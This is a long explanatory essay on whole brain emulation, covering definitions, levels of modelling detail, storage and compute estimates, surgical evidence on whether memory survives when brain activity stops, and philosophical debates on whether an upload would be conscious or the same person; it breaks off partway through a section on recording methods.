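# Brain Emulation: Whether an Uploaded Mind Would Be Intelligent or Conscious, and What Neural Decay and the Limits of Living Brains Change

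## What a brain emulation is and what is being asked about it

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of an entire brain that reproduces the brain's behaviour by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. An emulation of a particular person's brain, made to preserve that person's mind, is usually called an upload. Nobody has made either for a human or any other mammal. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) sets out the plan, which is to scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run the software on hardware powerful enough for the model to behave essentially as the original did.

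Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that an inventory of the brain's small parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate a brain without understanding how it works as a whole. The large-scale behaviour would follow from the parts and rules. They accept the odd consequence that researchers could learn everything about the parts and their interactions and still not understand how these produce intelligence or consciousness.

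### Neurons, synapses and wiring

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals through branching fibres (dendrites) and sends its own along another fibre, the axon. Most neurons signal in spikes, which are brief pulses of voltage. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that neurons in a living mouse spike at rates from less than once in a thousand seconds to fifty or more times per second.

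A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength. The human brain has more than 100 trillion of them, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of views from MIT brain researchers.

Activity strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and over longer periods the brain grows new connections and prunes old ones. Learning depends on these changes, which are called plasticity. A copied brain without plasticity might remember what its original knew on the day of the scan, but it could not learn anything lasting.

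Neuromodulation is a less targeted kind of chemical signalling. Dopamine, serotonin and a large family of small molecules called neuropeptides change how whole groups of neurons respond, sometimes for hours. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, relies on neuromodulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides.

The connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which others, and through how many synapses. It does not include the neurons' electrical spikes, and most existing maps include very little information about chemistry.

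### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can mimic the low-level functions of another closely enough to run its software. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the word to brains and distinguished it from simulation. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, whereas an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

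They also give a strict version. Write the state of the original system at time *t* as *x(t)*, and let it change by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, while a second rule *g* turns the state into outputs:

*x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, *O(t) = g(x(t))*

The model has its own state *X(t)*, rule of change *F* and output rule *G*. It simulates the original if its starting state, inputs and outputs match the original's within a tolerance. It emulates the original if *F* is also the same rule as the original's *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The condition on *F* excludes a model whose outputs match only because someone tuned *G* to make them match.

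Sandberg and Bostrom themselves point out that this standard is too strict for brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the model no longer behaves like the original. They suggest a softer standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise the brain already tolerates. Such an emulation would do something the original person might well have done, but not exactly what that person does next.

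Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction between emulation and simulation but defined both relative to a "chosen level of biophysical detail". In their definition, an emulation matches the original's outputs by implementing the same internal dynamics at that level, so that it "behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons". The same program could therefore be an emulation at the level of whole neurons but only a simulation at the level of molecules.

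Their example is a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the stored trace of the memory or report that there is none. The model falls short because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and a great many different brains could have written the same diary.

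The contrast is slightly less sharp than this suggests, because people often misremember their childhoods, and a faithful emulation of someone who confabulates would confabulate too. But the emulation would produce that person's false memory by the same process as the original, and the diary model has no access to that process.

Even a lifelong recording of a person's experiences and actions would not contain enough information to reconstruct their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom compare the data in such a recording, less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, with the 10¹⁴ or more synaptic strengths in a human brain. That leaves at most two bits per synapse, even if none of the data is used to specify where the synapses go. This limit applies to recovering the actual brain, and a likeness good enough to fool the person's colleagues might need much less information.

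Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation", the minimum a model must reach to count as an emulation. They grade models on criteria that include the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, plasticity, neuromodulation and resolution in time. A model that reaches the minimum may still be inaccurate, because accuracy is measured separately against the living animal. They use "whole brain" to mean at least 90% of the neurons. Others use these terms more loosely. The company Eon Systems, for example, claims a "whole-brain emulation" of a fruit fly in a virtual body, as Futurism reported in *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

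### History, and the routes to an upload

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea back to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined replacing brain cells with synthetic parts and thought this "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical analysis in 1989 and predicted a complete map of the human brain's cellular wiring within a few decades. At about the same time, Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* became the first to present the idea in technical terms to a popular audience. It describes software taking over from a conscious brain neuron by neuron.

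The 2008 roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It divided the job into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the resulting model. All three had advanced considerably by the 2025 report. Reconstructing one neuron and its connections cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The field is still tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

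The Oxford workshop set aside theory of mind and personal identity, and the 2025 report leaves out consciousness and the preservation of personality. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats uploading as a decision a person might one day have to make, whereas philosophers had mostly treated it as a thought experiment. He describes three ways of going from brain to upload.

In destructive uploading, researchers would freeze a brain, take it apart layer by layer, record where the neurons are and how they connect, and load this information into a model of neural dynamics. Chalmers reports that many people think this may be the first uploading method to become feasible.

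In gradual uploading, machinery replaces the brain a piece at a time. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next, until every neuron has an artificial replacement. Philosophers care about this route because one of the main arguments that an upload would be conscious relies on it. It looks unattractive as engineering, however. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the device would have to scan a living, changing brain while splicing itself in, and that anyone with the technology to do this could use it to scan the brain by disassembly.

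Non-destructive uploading would leave the original person alive, so that person and the upload would both claim the same life. It would require something like today's brain scanners, but detailed enough to record the activity of single neurons and synapses. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, and Sandberg and Bostrom had also judged the prospects poor.

### Intelligence, experience and identity

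If one of these routes succeeds, we can ask three questions about the copy. The first is whether it is intelligent, meaning whether it can do things such as learn, plan and cope with unfamiliar problems. The second is whether it is phenomenally conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the copy. The third is whether it is the same subject as the original, so that the person who agreed to the scan could expect to wake up in the machine.

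Sandberg and Bostrom list separate criteria for a successful emulation, including whether it fills a human social role, has subjective mental states, or counts as a continuation of the original mind. They say it is not obvious how these criteria relate to one another, and they limit themselves to the lower levels of their scale, such as reproducing the activity of one particular brain.

If friends and colleagues cannot tell an emulated office worker's replies from those of the woman she copies, there is little doubt that the emulation is intelligent, but more observation of the same kind will not show whether she feels anything. Chalmers argues that complete knowledge of a system's physical structure may be enough to tell whether it is intelligent, but does not seem to answer every question about its experience, and nobody has a "consciousness meter" to settle the matter directly. Even *Intrinsic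 Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which answers several objections to the idea of conscious simulations, allows that two systems could be indistinguishable in behaviour and self-report but differ in what they experience, provided that their internal structure differs in the right way.

Consciousness does not imply human-level intelligence either. A mouse very probably has experiences, but it could not do the office worker's job. An early, error-ridden emulation of a human brain might likewise be able to suffer but not be useful for much.

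Chalmers separates identity from consciousness by imagining a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of you, with the same organisation and the same kinds of conscious states. You would survive if someone killed this twin, and you would die if someone killed you, even if the twin lived. So establishing that an upload would be conscious would not settle whether you would survive as that upload. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* makes the same point more generally: two physical systems with the same organisation are two instances of a process, just as two similar brains are not one person. Identity also doesn't guarantee experience from moment to moment, since a patient under deep anaesthesia is, on most views, still the same person.

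Catherine Liang, one of the brain researchers in the McGovern Institute collection, fears a process that copies a person's consciousness while the original dies. The copy would pass the tests for intelligence and experience even though the original person had died.

### Two meanings of "in vivo" limits

*In vivo* means "in the living animal", and "the limits of in vivo brain conditions" can mean either of two things.

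One limit is that a living brain is hard to measure. The tissue moves with every heartbeat, the instrument must not injure it, and most of it lies too deep to image in fine detail. Researchers therefore record activity while the animal is alive, then kill it, fix its brain chemically, slice the brain and map its wiring. Such limits affect how good a copy anyone could make.

The other issue is how well the original brain performs, given the limits a living body puts on it. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on the energy the blood supplies, and compute with cells that are slower than electronics. Chalmers starts from these limits, remarking that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their "biological core entirely".

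Whether a brain can be scanned alive is a separate question from how good its design is and how much its body limits it. Even a perfect scan would copy whatever shortcuts evolution has left in the brain's design, although a computer might then run that design faster.

### From 300 neurons to 86 billion

Nobody has emulated the brain of any mammal. The figures below show how much remains to be done. The human neuron count comes from Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay that grew out of work on the 2025 report, and the rest come from the report itself.

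| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at synaptic resolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, several times over |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Whole adult brain |
| Mouse | about 70 million | About 1 mm³ of visual cortex, most of it not yet checked by hand |
| Human | about 86 billion | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked |

From worm to fly the count rises nearly 500-fold, from fly to mouse 500-fold again, and from mouse to human about 1,200-fold.

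Large simulations can make the gap look smaller than it is, because they can match a human brain's neuron count without reproducing any person's connections. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120th of real speed, taking roughly ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity. The group had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan whose resolution, according to the Asimov Press essay, was a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They had also cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

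A more recent model of the mouse cortex, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, includes far more biological detail. It has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. A mouse brain has some 70 million neurons, most of them in the cerebellum, so the model has about a seventh as many.

The McGovern Institute article cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a full wiring map of the mouse brain. The Asimov Press essay suggests that one could be made in about five years for $100 million, using new methods for enlarging tissue, colour-coding neurons and tracing them automatically. A map would be only part of what an emulation needs. According to the same essay, an emulation must also include non-neuronal cells, hormones, accurate neural activity and plasticity, and no existing model of any animal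 has them all.

Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, says that scientists have still not emulated its brain activity on a computer. He concludes that wiring alone does not contain enough information, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

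## The brain as a state vector

The wiring that Deng finds insufficient is one part of the brain's *state vector*, the list of all the quantities whose values at one moment, together with the laws of change and the inputs, determine how the brain changes from then on. The term comes from physics and control theory. The state vector of a satellite coasting around the Earth has six entries, three for position and three for velocity, and anyone who has those six numbers and the law of gravity can calculate the orbit. Physicists also use "state vector" for the state of a quantum system, but using the term for the brain does not assume that quantum effects matter.

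### Fast state, slow state and input

For a brain it helps to split the list in two and write one law for each part:

*dx/dt = f(x, θ, u)*, *dθ/dt = g(x, θ)*

Here *x(t)* is the fast state, which changes within milliseconds to minutes. It includes the voltage across each neuron's membrane and the concentrations of calcium and signalling chemicals. The slow state, *θ(t)*, lasts for days to years and includes the wiring, the strengths of the synapses and the number of ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through) in each stretch of membrane. The input, *u(t)*, is everything that reaches the brain from outside, such as hormones in the blood and signals from the eyes.

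*dx/dt* and *dθ/dt* are the rates at which *x* and *θ* change. The law *f* gives the change in the fast state, which depends on present activity, wiring and input. The law *g* describes plasticity, and it depends on *x* because activity strengthens and weakens synapses. (In Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, *g* stood for the output rule.) Engineers would call *θ* the model's parameters and hold them constant during a short experiment. A brain's parameters change as it learns, so the full state vector is the pair (*x*, *θ*).

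A pair of neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose neuron A sends signals to neuron B, and B follows the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest models of a spiking cell. It treats the membrane as a capacitor with a leak:

*C dV/dt = −(V − V₀)/R + I*

*V* is B's voltage, *V₀* its resting voltage, *C* and *R* the capacitance and resistance of its membrane, and *I* the incoming current. When *V* reaches a threshold, B spikes and *V* returns to *V₀*. Each spike from A adds to *I* in proportion to the strength *w* of the synapse between them. *V* is therefore an entry in *x*, *w* is an entry in *θ*, and any current from outside the pair is *u*. For *g*, a modeller might choose a rule that raises *w* when A spikes tens of milliseconds before B and lowers it when B spikes first. The computer calculates how *V* and *w* change over the next fraction of a millisecond, updates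 them, and repeats. A whole-brain emulation would do the same with far more entries and more complex laws.

The border between fast and slow quantities is blurred. Sandberg and Bostrom mention synapses that weaken or strengthen after repeated use, for longer than a spike lasts but not for hours. They also note that some of the small spines on which synapses sit change within hours or days, while most last for months. Where the border falls doesn't matter much, as long as every quantity that makes a difference is on one list or the other.

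A file that holds *x* and *θ* records the brain's state at one instant. It does not remember or decide anything while it sits on a disk, just as a chess position written on paper is not a game in progress. To produce behaviour from it, someone has to supply the laws *f* and *g*, a source of input, and a machine that applies the laws repeatedly. If an upload has a mind at all, the mind is this running process. Later sections discuss whether the process would involve any experience. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, and they conclude that a human emulation would need some kind of body and surroundings, real or simulated, to run for long.

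### Levels of detail and what they cost

The definition leaves open which quantities make a difference. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible answers, adapted from a scale that John Fiala presented at the Oxford workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level tracks everything the previous one did and adds finer detail. The memory and processing figures are their 2008 estimates for a human brain running in real time. A compartment is a small piece of a neuron that the model treats as having a single voltage.

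| Level | What the vector holds | Memory (2008 estimate) | Operations per second (2008 estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Computational module | High-level representations, as in classic AI | none given | none given |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | About 100,000 regions and their links | 30 megabytes | none given |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 terabytes | 10¹⁵ |
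| 4. Spiking neural network | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 8 petabytes | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages, currents and modulation in each compartment | 10 petabytes | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 exabyte | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10 exabytes | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 100 exabytes | 10²⁷ |
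| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes are | 1 zettabyte | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Type, position and velocity of every molecule | 310,000 zettabytes | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | none given | none given |

(A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, an exabyte 10¹⁸ and a zettabyte 10²¹.)

Level 5 needs hardly more memory than level 4 but ten thousand times the processing, mostly because each compartment needs far more arithmetic per step and more steps per second. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two suspected that early emulations would need some elements from levels 8 and 9. Fiala thought that level 4 is the least detailed level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, and that a full account of what neurons compute probably requires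 level 6 or finer.

All of these guesses assume that a sufficient level exists above single atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption *scale separation*. Computers have scale separation, since one can predict what a program will do from its bits without following the electric currents in the chips. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies keep altering the large ones, so the scales don't separate. If brains are like this, a model at any practical level would leave out causes that matter, and whole brain emulation would be infeasible. The evidence is mixed. Electrically stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances sometimes grow. But brains keep working despite considerable random molecular noise, which would be unlikely if every molecule mattered.

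Zanichelli and colleagues consider hardware needs "radically uncertain" for the same reason, and their 2025 estimates cover only two models. The simpler one uses leaky neurons like B above. The more detailed one gives each neuron five compartments, models its ion channels explicitly, and includes synapses that weaken with use and then recover. On these assumptions, a single modern graphics processor could simulate the brain of a worm or a fly. A mouse brain would need a small cluster of processors, and a human brain a very large one, close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 processors.

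Emulating a mouse brain would take an estimated 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so simple scaling suggests roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second and 1 to 2.5 petabytes. The supercomputer El Capitan can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and has 5.4 petabytes of memory, so in principle the hardware already exists.

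This is a hundred-thousandth of the 2008 estimate for level 5, even though the more demanding 2025 model also has compartments and ion channels. Much of the gap comes from how finely each group divided the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron, compared with five in the 2025 model. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that real neurons might need hundreds. Both of their models also leave out neuromodulation, non-neuronal cells and lasting plasticity, which in the equations means setting *g* to zero.

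The expected bottleneck has also changed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing power was among the things most likely to hold emulation back. They projected that, if supercomputers kept improving at the usual rate, a million dollars might buy enough of it for level 4 by 2019 and for level 5 by 2033. The level 4 projection was too optimistic, since supercomputers of El Capitan's class typically cost around $600 million. In the 2025 report, the main constraints for mammals are memory and the speed at which data can travel between chips. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of links between chips has grown by a factor of only 1.4. This helps explain why the Fudan group's machine ran its brain model slowly even though it looked powerful enough on paper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating a synapse only when a spike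 arrives, instead of ten thousand times a second, would cut the processing by a couple of orders of magnitude, although by less in dense networks that fire a lot.

### How big the vector is

The storage for a simple version of the vector is easy to work out. Take 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. If the file lists synapses under the neuron that sends the signal, then each entry needs only the address of the receiving neuron and a strength. An address takes 37 bits, because 2³⁶ is about 69 billion, which is too few, and 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. With 32 bits for the strength, each synapse takes 69 bits, and the slow state comes to

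10¹⁴ × 69 bits ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 0.9 petabytes.

For the fast state, allow each neuron ten variables of 4 bytes:

8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 10 × 4 bytes ≈ 3.4 terabytes.

The fast state would fit on a single hard drive, and the slow state is about 250 times as large. The 2008 figure of 8 petabytes for level 4 is higher mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed ten times as many synapses.

These numbers depend on which variables are included. Temporary changes in synapses need one to three extra variables per synapse, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. At 4 bytes each, these add 0.4 to 1.2 petabytes to the fast state, making it comparable in size to the slow state. If glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) process information in fine detail, storage would increase at least tenfold. However, 32 bits is probably more than a synapse's strength requires. The estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected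 range from a quarter of a bit to five bits of information per synapse. At five bits, and without the extra variables or glia, the total falls to about half a petabyte, nearly all of it addresses that record which neurons are connected.

Raw images take up far more space. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a synapse-level scan of a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which is two to three million times the 0.9 petabytes above and at least an eighth of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. Most of that data shows where membranes run. Software needs it to trace each fibre from slice to slice, but once the software has established that one neuron synapses onto another, an address and a strength can replace the images of the route between them. Deleting the images is safe only if the address and strength record enough detail. Anyone who later found that the shape of a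 dendritic spine or the position of some protein mattered would want the images back.

The vector is also much larger than what a person can be shown to have learned. In a 1986 estimate included in Sandberg and Bostrom's collection, Landauer assumed, based on memory experiments, that people take in about two bits per second while awake. Over a lifetime that comes to about 1.5 × 10⁹ bits, or less than 200 megabytes. Either most of the brain's state has little to do with what someone could report remembering, or the brain stores memories very redundantly. In both cases, nobody knows how to find and copy only the learned information, so an emulation has to copy the whole state.

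### What survives when activity stops

A copy may not need both parts of the vector. If a person's memories and character depended on an unbroken pattern of activity, a scanner would have to capture every voltage at a single instant, and no method that starts with a dead or frozen brain could work. Heart surgery provides a test of whether they depend on it.

Surgeons who repair the aorta close to the heart sometimes have to stop the patient's blood flow. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, they first cool the patient to around 20 °C or below so that the brain can go without oxygen for a while. They often wait until the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, is flat. According to *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass*, a review of practice in children's heart surgery, the temperature at which this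 happens varies greatly between patients, and activity resumes when blood returns and the brain warms.

Patients generally wake up as themselves. In a comparison summarised in CTSNet's *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, 29 patients had aortic surgery with circulatory arrest and 33 had it without. Both groups had similar cognitive scores before and after surgery. Eleven patients with arrest and thirteen without had some cognitive deficit afterwards, including declines in certain kinds of memory, and deficits were not more common after longer arrests. So the operation did some harm, but stopping the circulation added none that the tests could detect. In *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues interviewed 29 patients with cognitively demanding lives, along with people who knew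 them well, and reported full preservation of cognitive abilities. Interviews can miss subtle losses, but they are quite good at detecting whether someone has forgotten their profession or become a different person, which is the kind of loss at issue here.

Electrical activity may not always stop completely. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, enrolled 36 patients and obtained usable EEG recordings from nine. During the arrest, six recordings were flat and three showed delta waves, the slow waves typical of deep sleep. The team also played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones. None of the 35 patients interviewed afterwards remembered hearing them, but three named those fruits when asked for the first three that came to mind. Ross and colleagues read this as a hint of some awareness during the arrest. The evidence is thin.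 People might well name those fruits anyway, and all three recordings with delta waves were flat just before and just after the arrest, which is a strange pattern for a brain that had just lost its blood supply. Even if the delta waves were real, six patients had flat recordings throughout the arrest, and 35 of the 36 recovered well enough within days to pass a short test of memory and orientation and give an interview.

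A flat EEG from a strip of sensors on the forehead does not prove that every neuron in the brain is silent. Circulatory arrest also does not erase the whole fast state. Cold slows chemistry, so many concentrations and protein states presumably stay close to where they were. The review *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* found that longer electrical silence was associated with worse neurological outcomes in some studies, though a brain that is silent for longer has often gone without blood for longer too.

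With those limits, the surgical evidence supports the conclusion that long-term memory and personality do not depend on continuous firing. When the brain warms up, its slow state and surviving chemistry are enough to restart normal activity. An emulator could therefore probably start *x* from plausible resting values and let the model settle, without knowing what each neuron was doing at the moment of the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom reach the same view from coma patients and from people who recovered after nearly drowning in cold water. They expect the main loss to be memory of the period just before the scan, because whatever the person was holding in mind then may exist only as activity. They rate it "very unlikely" that an emulation needs the dynamical state, which matters because most of the scanning methods they discuss could not capture it.

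### Mandelbaum's argument that a connectome is not enough

The slow state is what matters, and wiring is only part of it. In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues against relying on wiring. He thinks whole brain emulation is attractive because it offers a way to produce a mind without understanding minds, as long as someone copies the connectome. This works only if differences below the level of neurons and their connections don't affect psychology, and he thinks they plainly do.

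His main evidence is neuromodulation. Every neuron and synapse in *C. elegans* is subject to it. A modulator can switch a neuron from steady spiking to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, without changing the wiring. In humans, drugs can bring on sleep, excitement or hallucinations within minutes, probably without changing the connectome. Common antidepressants act on serotonin, not on the wiring. Levels of testosterone and cortisol, which are made largely outside the brain, help predict aggression.

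Mandelbaum concludes that a defender of uploading must either accept that consciousness depends on our particular biology, in which case copying functions will not reproduce it, or become a "subneural functionalist". Subneural functionalists hold that mental states are defined by their causal roles, but that the parts filling those roles are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. He thinks this second option ruins the practical case for emulation, because the lower the level, the more one has to know and copy. If emulation required duplicating the brain molecule for molecule, the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future.

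He also applies this to intelligence and identity. Intelligent agents need motivation, and motivation seems to involve feeling. An upload that left out whatever produces such feelings might have no desires. On many theories of belief, it would then have no beliefs either, and would be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to direct. People also see being calm or energetic as part of who they are. If those traits depend on chemistry missing from the connectome, the upload of a lively person could be sluggish.

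This seems right as an argument against copying only the connectome, and Deng's view of the worm supports it. But the 2008 roadmap does not propose copying only the connectome. Level 5 includes modulation, level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters, and Sandberg and Bostrom write that modelling all modulatory interactions is "probably crucial". Neuromodulation is also one of Zanichelli and colleagues' criteria for a minimal emulation. People who plan emulations are mostly subneural functionalists already, and they expect the added detail to require more processing. On the 2008 figures, going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the processing by ten million. Duplicating every molecule would multiply it by another factor of 10¹⁸, and Mandelbaum says little about the levels in between.

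Storing a description of how neurons respond to chemical signals would be far easier than measuring those responses. Sandberg and Bostrom count about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. If describing each neuron's response to all of them took 300 numbers of 4 bytes each, this would add about 0.1 petabytes, or roughly an eighth, to the slow state in the calculation above. If the numbers differed from synapse to synapse, they would add 120 petabytes, which is large but within reach of a big data centre.

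The two sides also disagree about whether lower levels require more knowledge. Mandelbaum says they do. Sandberg and Bostrom say that lower levels require more data and computing but less understanding, because the mechanics of molecules are well understood and the functions of brain regions are not. They are right about the lowest levels, where computing is the obstacle. Even on special hardware, simulations that follow individual atoms in an ion channel cover a few microseconds at most. Mandelbaum has the stronger case for levels 5 to 7, where an emulation would most likely have to work, because the law *f* there includes the behaviour of hundreds of channels, receptors and modulators, some of which biologists are still discovering.

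The examples of drugs and hormones prove less than they seem to, because a sedative changes the fast state for an evening and the person who took it is still the same person the next day. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a view on which identity rests on long-term memories and personality traits stored in the brain, while hormonal effects and moods come and go. Someone's usual level of energy is harder to dismiss because it persists, but something must keep it stable, such as the number of receptors on certain cells or the output of a gland. The receptor numbers belong in *θ*, and the gland belongs in a model of the body that supplies *u*. An emulation that included both should reproduce the lively person's energy, at least in behaviour. It would also act on its goals as the original did, so the remaining worry about motivation is whether anything could have goals without feeling, which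 is a dispute about consciousness rather than connectomes.

### Noise and chaos

Suppose that someone did record the right vector at the right level. The copy and the original would still part ways almost at once. One reason is that the two receive different input from the first moment. Another is that the brain is very plausibly chaotic, so that a small error *δ₀* in the starting state grows roughly exponentially,

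*δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)*,

where *λ* measures how fast nearby states separate. Better measurement helps surprisingly little against this. If errors doubled every 10 milliseconds (a number chosen only for illustration), then measuring everything a thousand times more precisely would allow ten more doublings, or an extra tenth of a second of accurate prediction. Storing each variable in 64 bits instead of 32 would buy at most another third of a second.

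Noise rules out an identical future even for a perfect copy. Synapses transmit unreliably. Inside a spine, or near a gene, the number of molecules involved can be so small that random collisions decide whether a chemical signal passes or a gene switches on. The equation for the fast state therefore needs an extra term:

*dx/dt = f(x, θ, u) + noise*.

With this term, the state vector fixes a range of possible futures and their probabilities, rather than a single future. A person returned to her exact state at noon on Tuesday would not live through exactly the same afternoon again, so it would be odd to require an emulation to reproduce it.

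A copy can reasonably share this spread of possible futures with the original. If a woman picks tea on about seven mornings in ten, her emulation should do so too, though not necessarily on the same mornings. It should also be as likely as she is to lose her temper in a given argument or solve a given puzzle. The computer does not have to reproduce the actual noise in her brain to match these probabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that random numbers from an ordinary generator would be enough, unless what looks like noise comes from some hidden variable, for which they see no evidence.

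Noise also limits the precision needed to emulate a brain, which answers the common objection that brains are analogue and computers digital. Each extra bit in a stored number halves the rounding error. Electrical recordings from brain tissue typically show signals on the order of millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of around a hundred to one. Seven or eight bits are enough to store such a signal down to the level of the noise, and any further bits would record only noise.

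Researchers can determine how much deviation to allow by repeating a stimulus and measuring how much an animal's own responses vary. Zanichelli and colleagues report that ZAPBench, a benchmark for models of the larval zebrafish, is based on this idea. A model receives 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and has to predict the next 30 seconds. The test is modest because it samples activity only once a second and covers half a minute, whereas personality shows over years.

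Over those longer periods, random differences in activity can cause lasting differences in the synapses, because the law *g* depends on *x*. Two copies that start with the same dispositions will gradually acquire different memories and habits, much as one person would have turned out differently had they lived through a different year.

Errors in the copied values of *θ* should be treated with more caution than noise. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard allows errors as large as the brain's own noise. This works well for independent errors, which tend to cancel out across thousands of synapses, but a bias does not cancel out. If a staining method made every inhibitory synapse look 5% weaker than it was, the error at any single synapse might be well below the noise, yet every neuron in the model would receive too little inhibition all the time, and the emulation's typical behaviour could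 end up far from the original person's.

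## What can be measured in a living brain

The wiring map alone would not reveal a bias like that, but researchers could catch it by running the model and comparing its activity with recordings from a living brain. They also need such recordings to build the model, because a wiring map leaves out many of the numbers in the slow state, such as how easily each neuron spikes and how strongly each synapse acts. A modeller estimates these numbers by adjusting them until the model's neurons fire the way the real ones did. So even if an emulation can do without the voltages at the moment of the scan, researchers must have recorded a great deal of neural activity beforehand.

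Researchers have to record neural activity in a living brain because it stops at death. They have to map the wiring after death because the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, and following them requires cutting the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and imaging it with an electron microscope.

The most informative data come from recording neural activity and imaging the tissue's structure in the same animal. The MICrONS consortium recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over fourteen 80-minute sessions, then imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue with electron microscopes. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have done something similar with the zebrafish larva whose activity is the basis of ZAPBench. According to Asimov Press, the zebrafish work took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

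### Calcium imaging, voltage imaging and electrodes

Calcium imaging follows more single neurons at once than any other method. Researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that fluoresces when it binds calcium. When a neuron spikes, calcium rushes in, and a microscope films the protein lighting up. In a mouse, a surgeon must first put a window in the skull. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish, about half the neurons in the worm, and about a million neurons in the mouse cortex.

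The drawback is that this method is slow. With one widely used protein, the signal takes about 60 milliseconds to rise halfway and 150 to fall halfway. Newer versions rise in under 10 milliseconds, but then the microscope is the slower part, often taking only 1 to 30 images per second. The recording of a million mouse neurons took two images per second. At that rate, a neuron firing 50 times a second would spike 25 times between images, and the recording would show only that it had been active.

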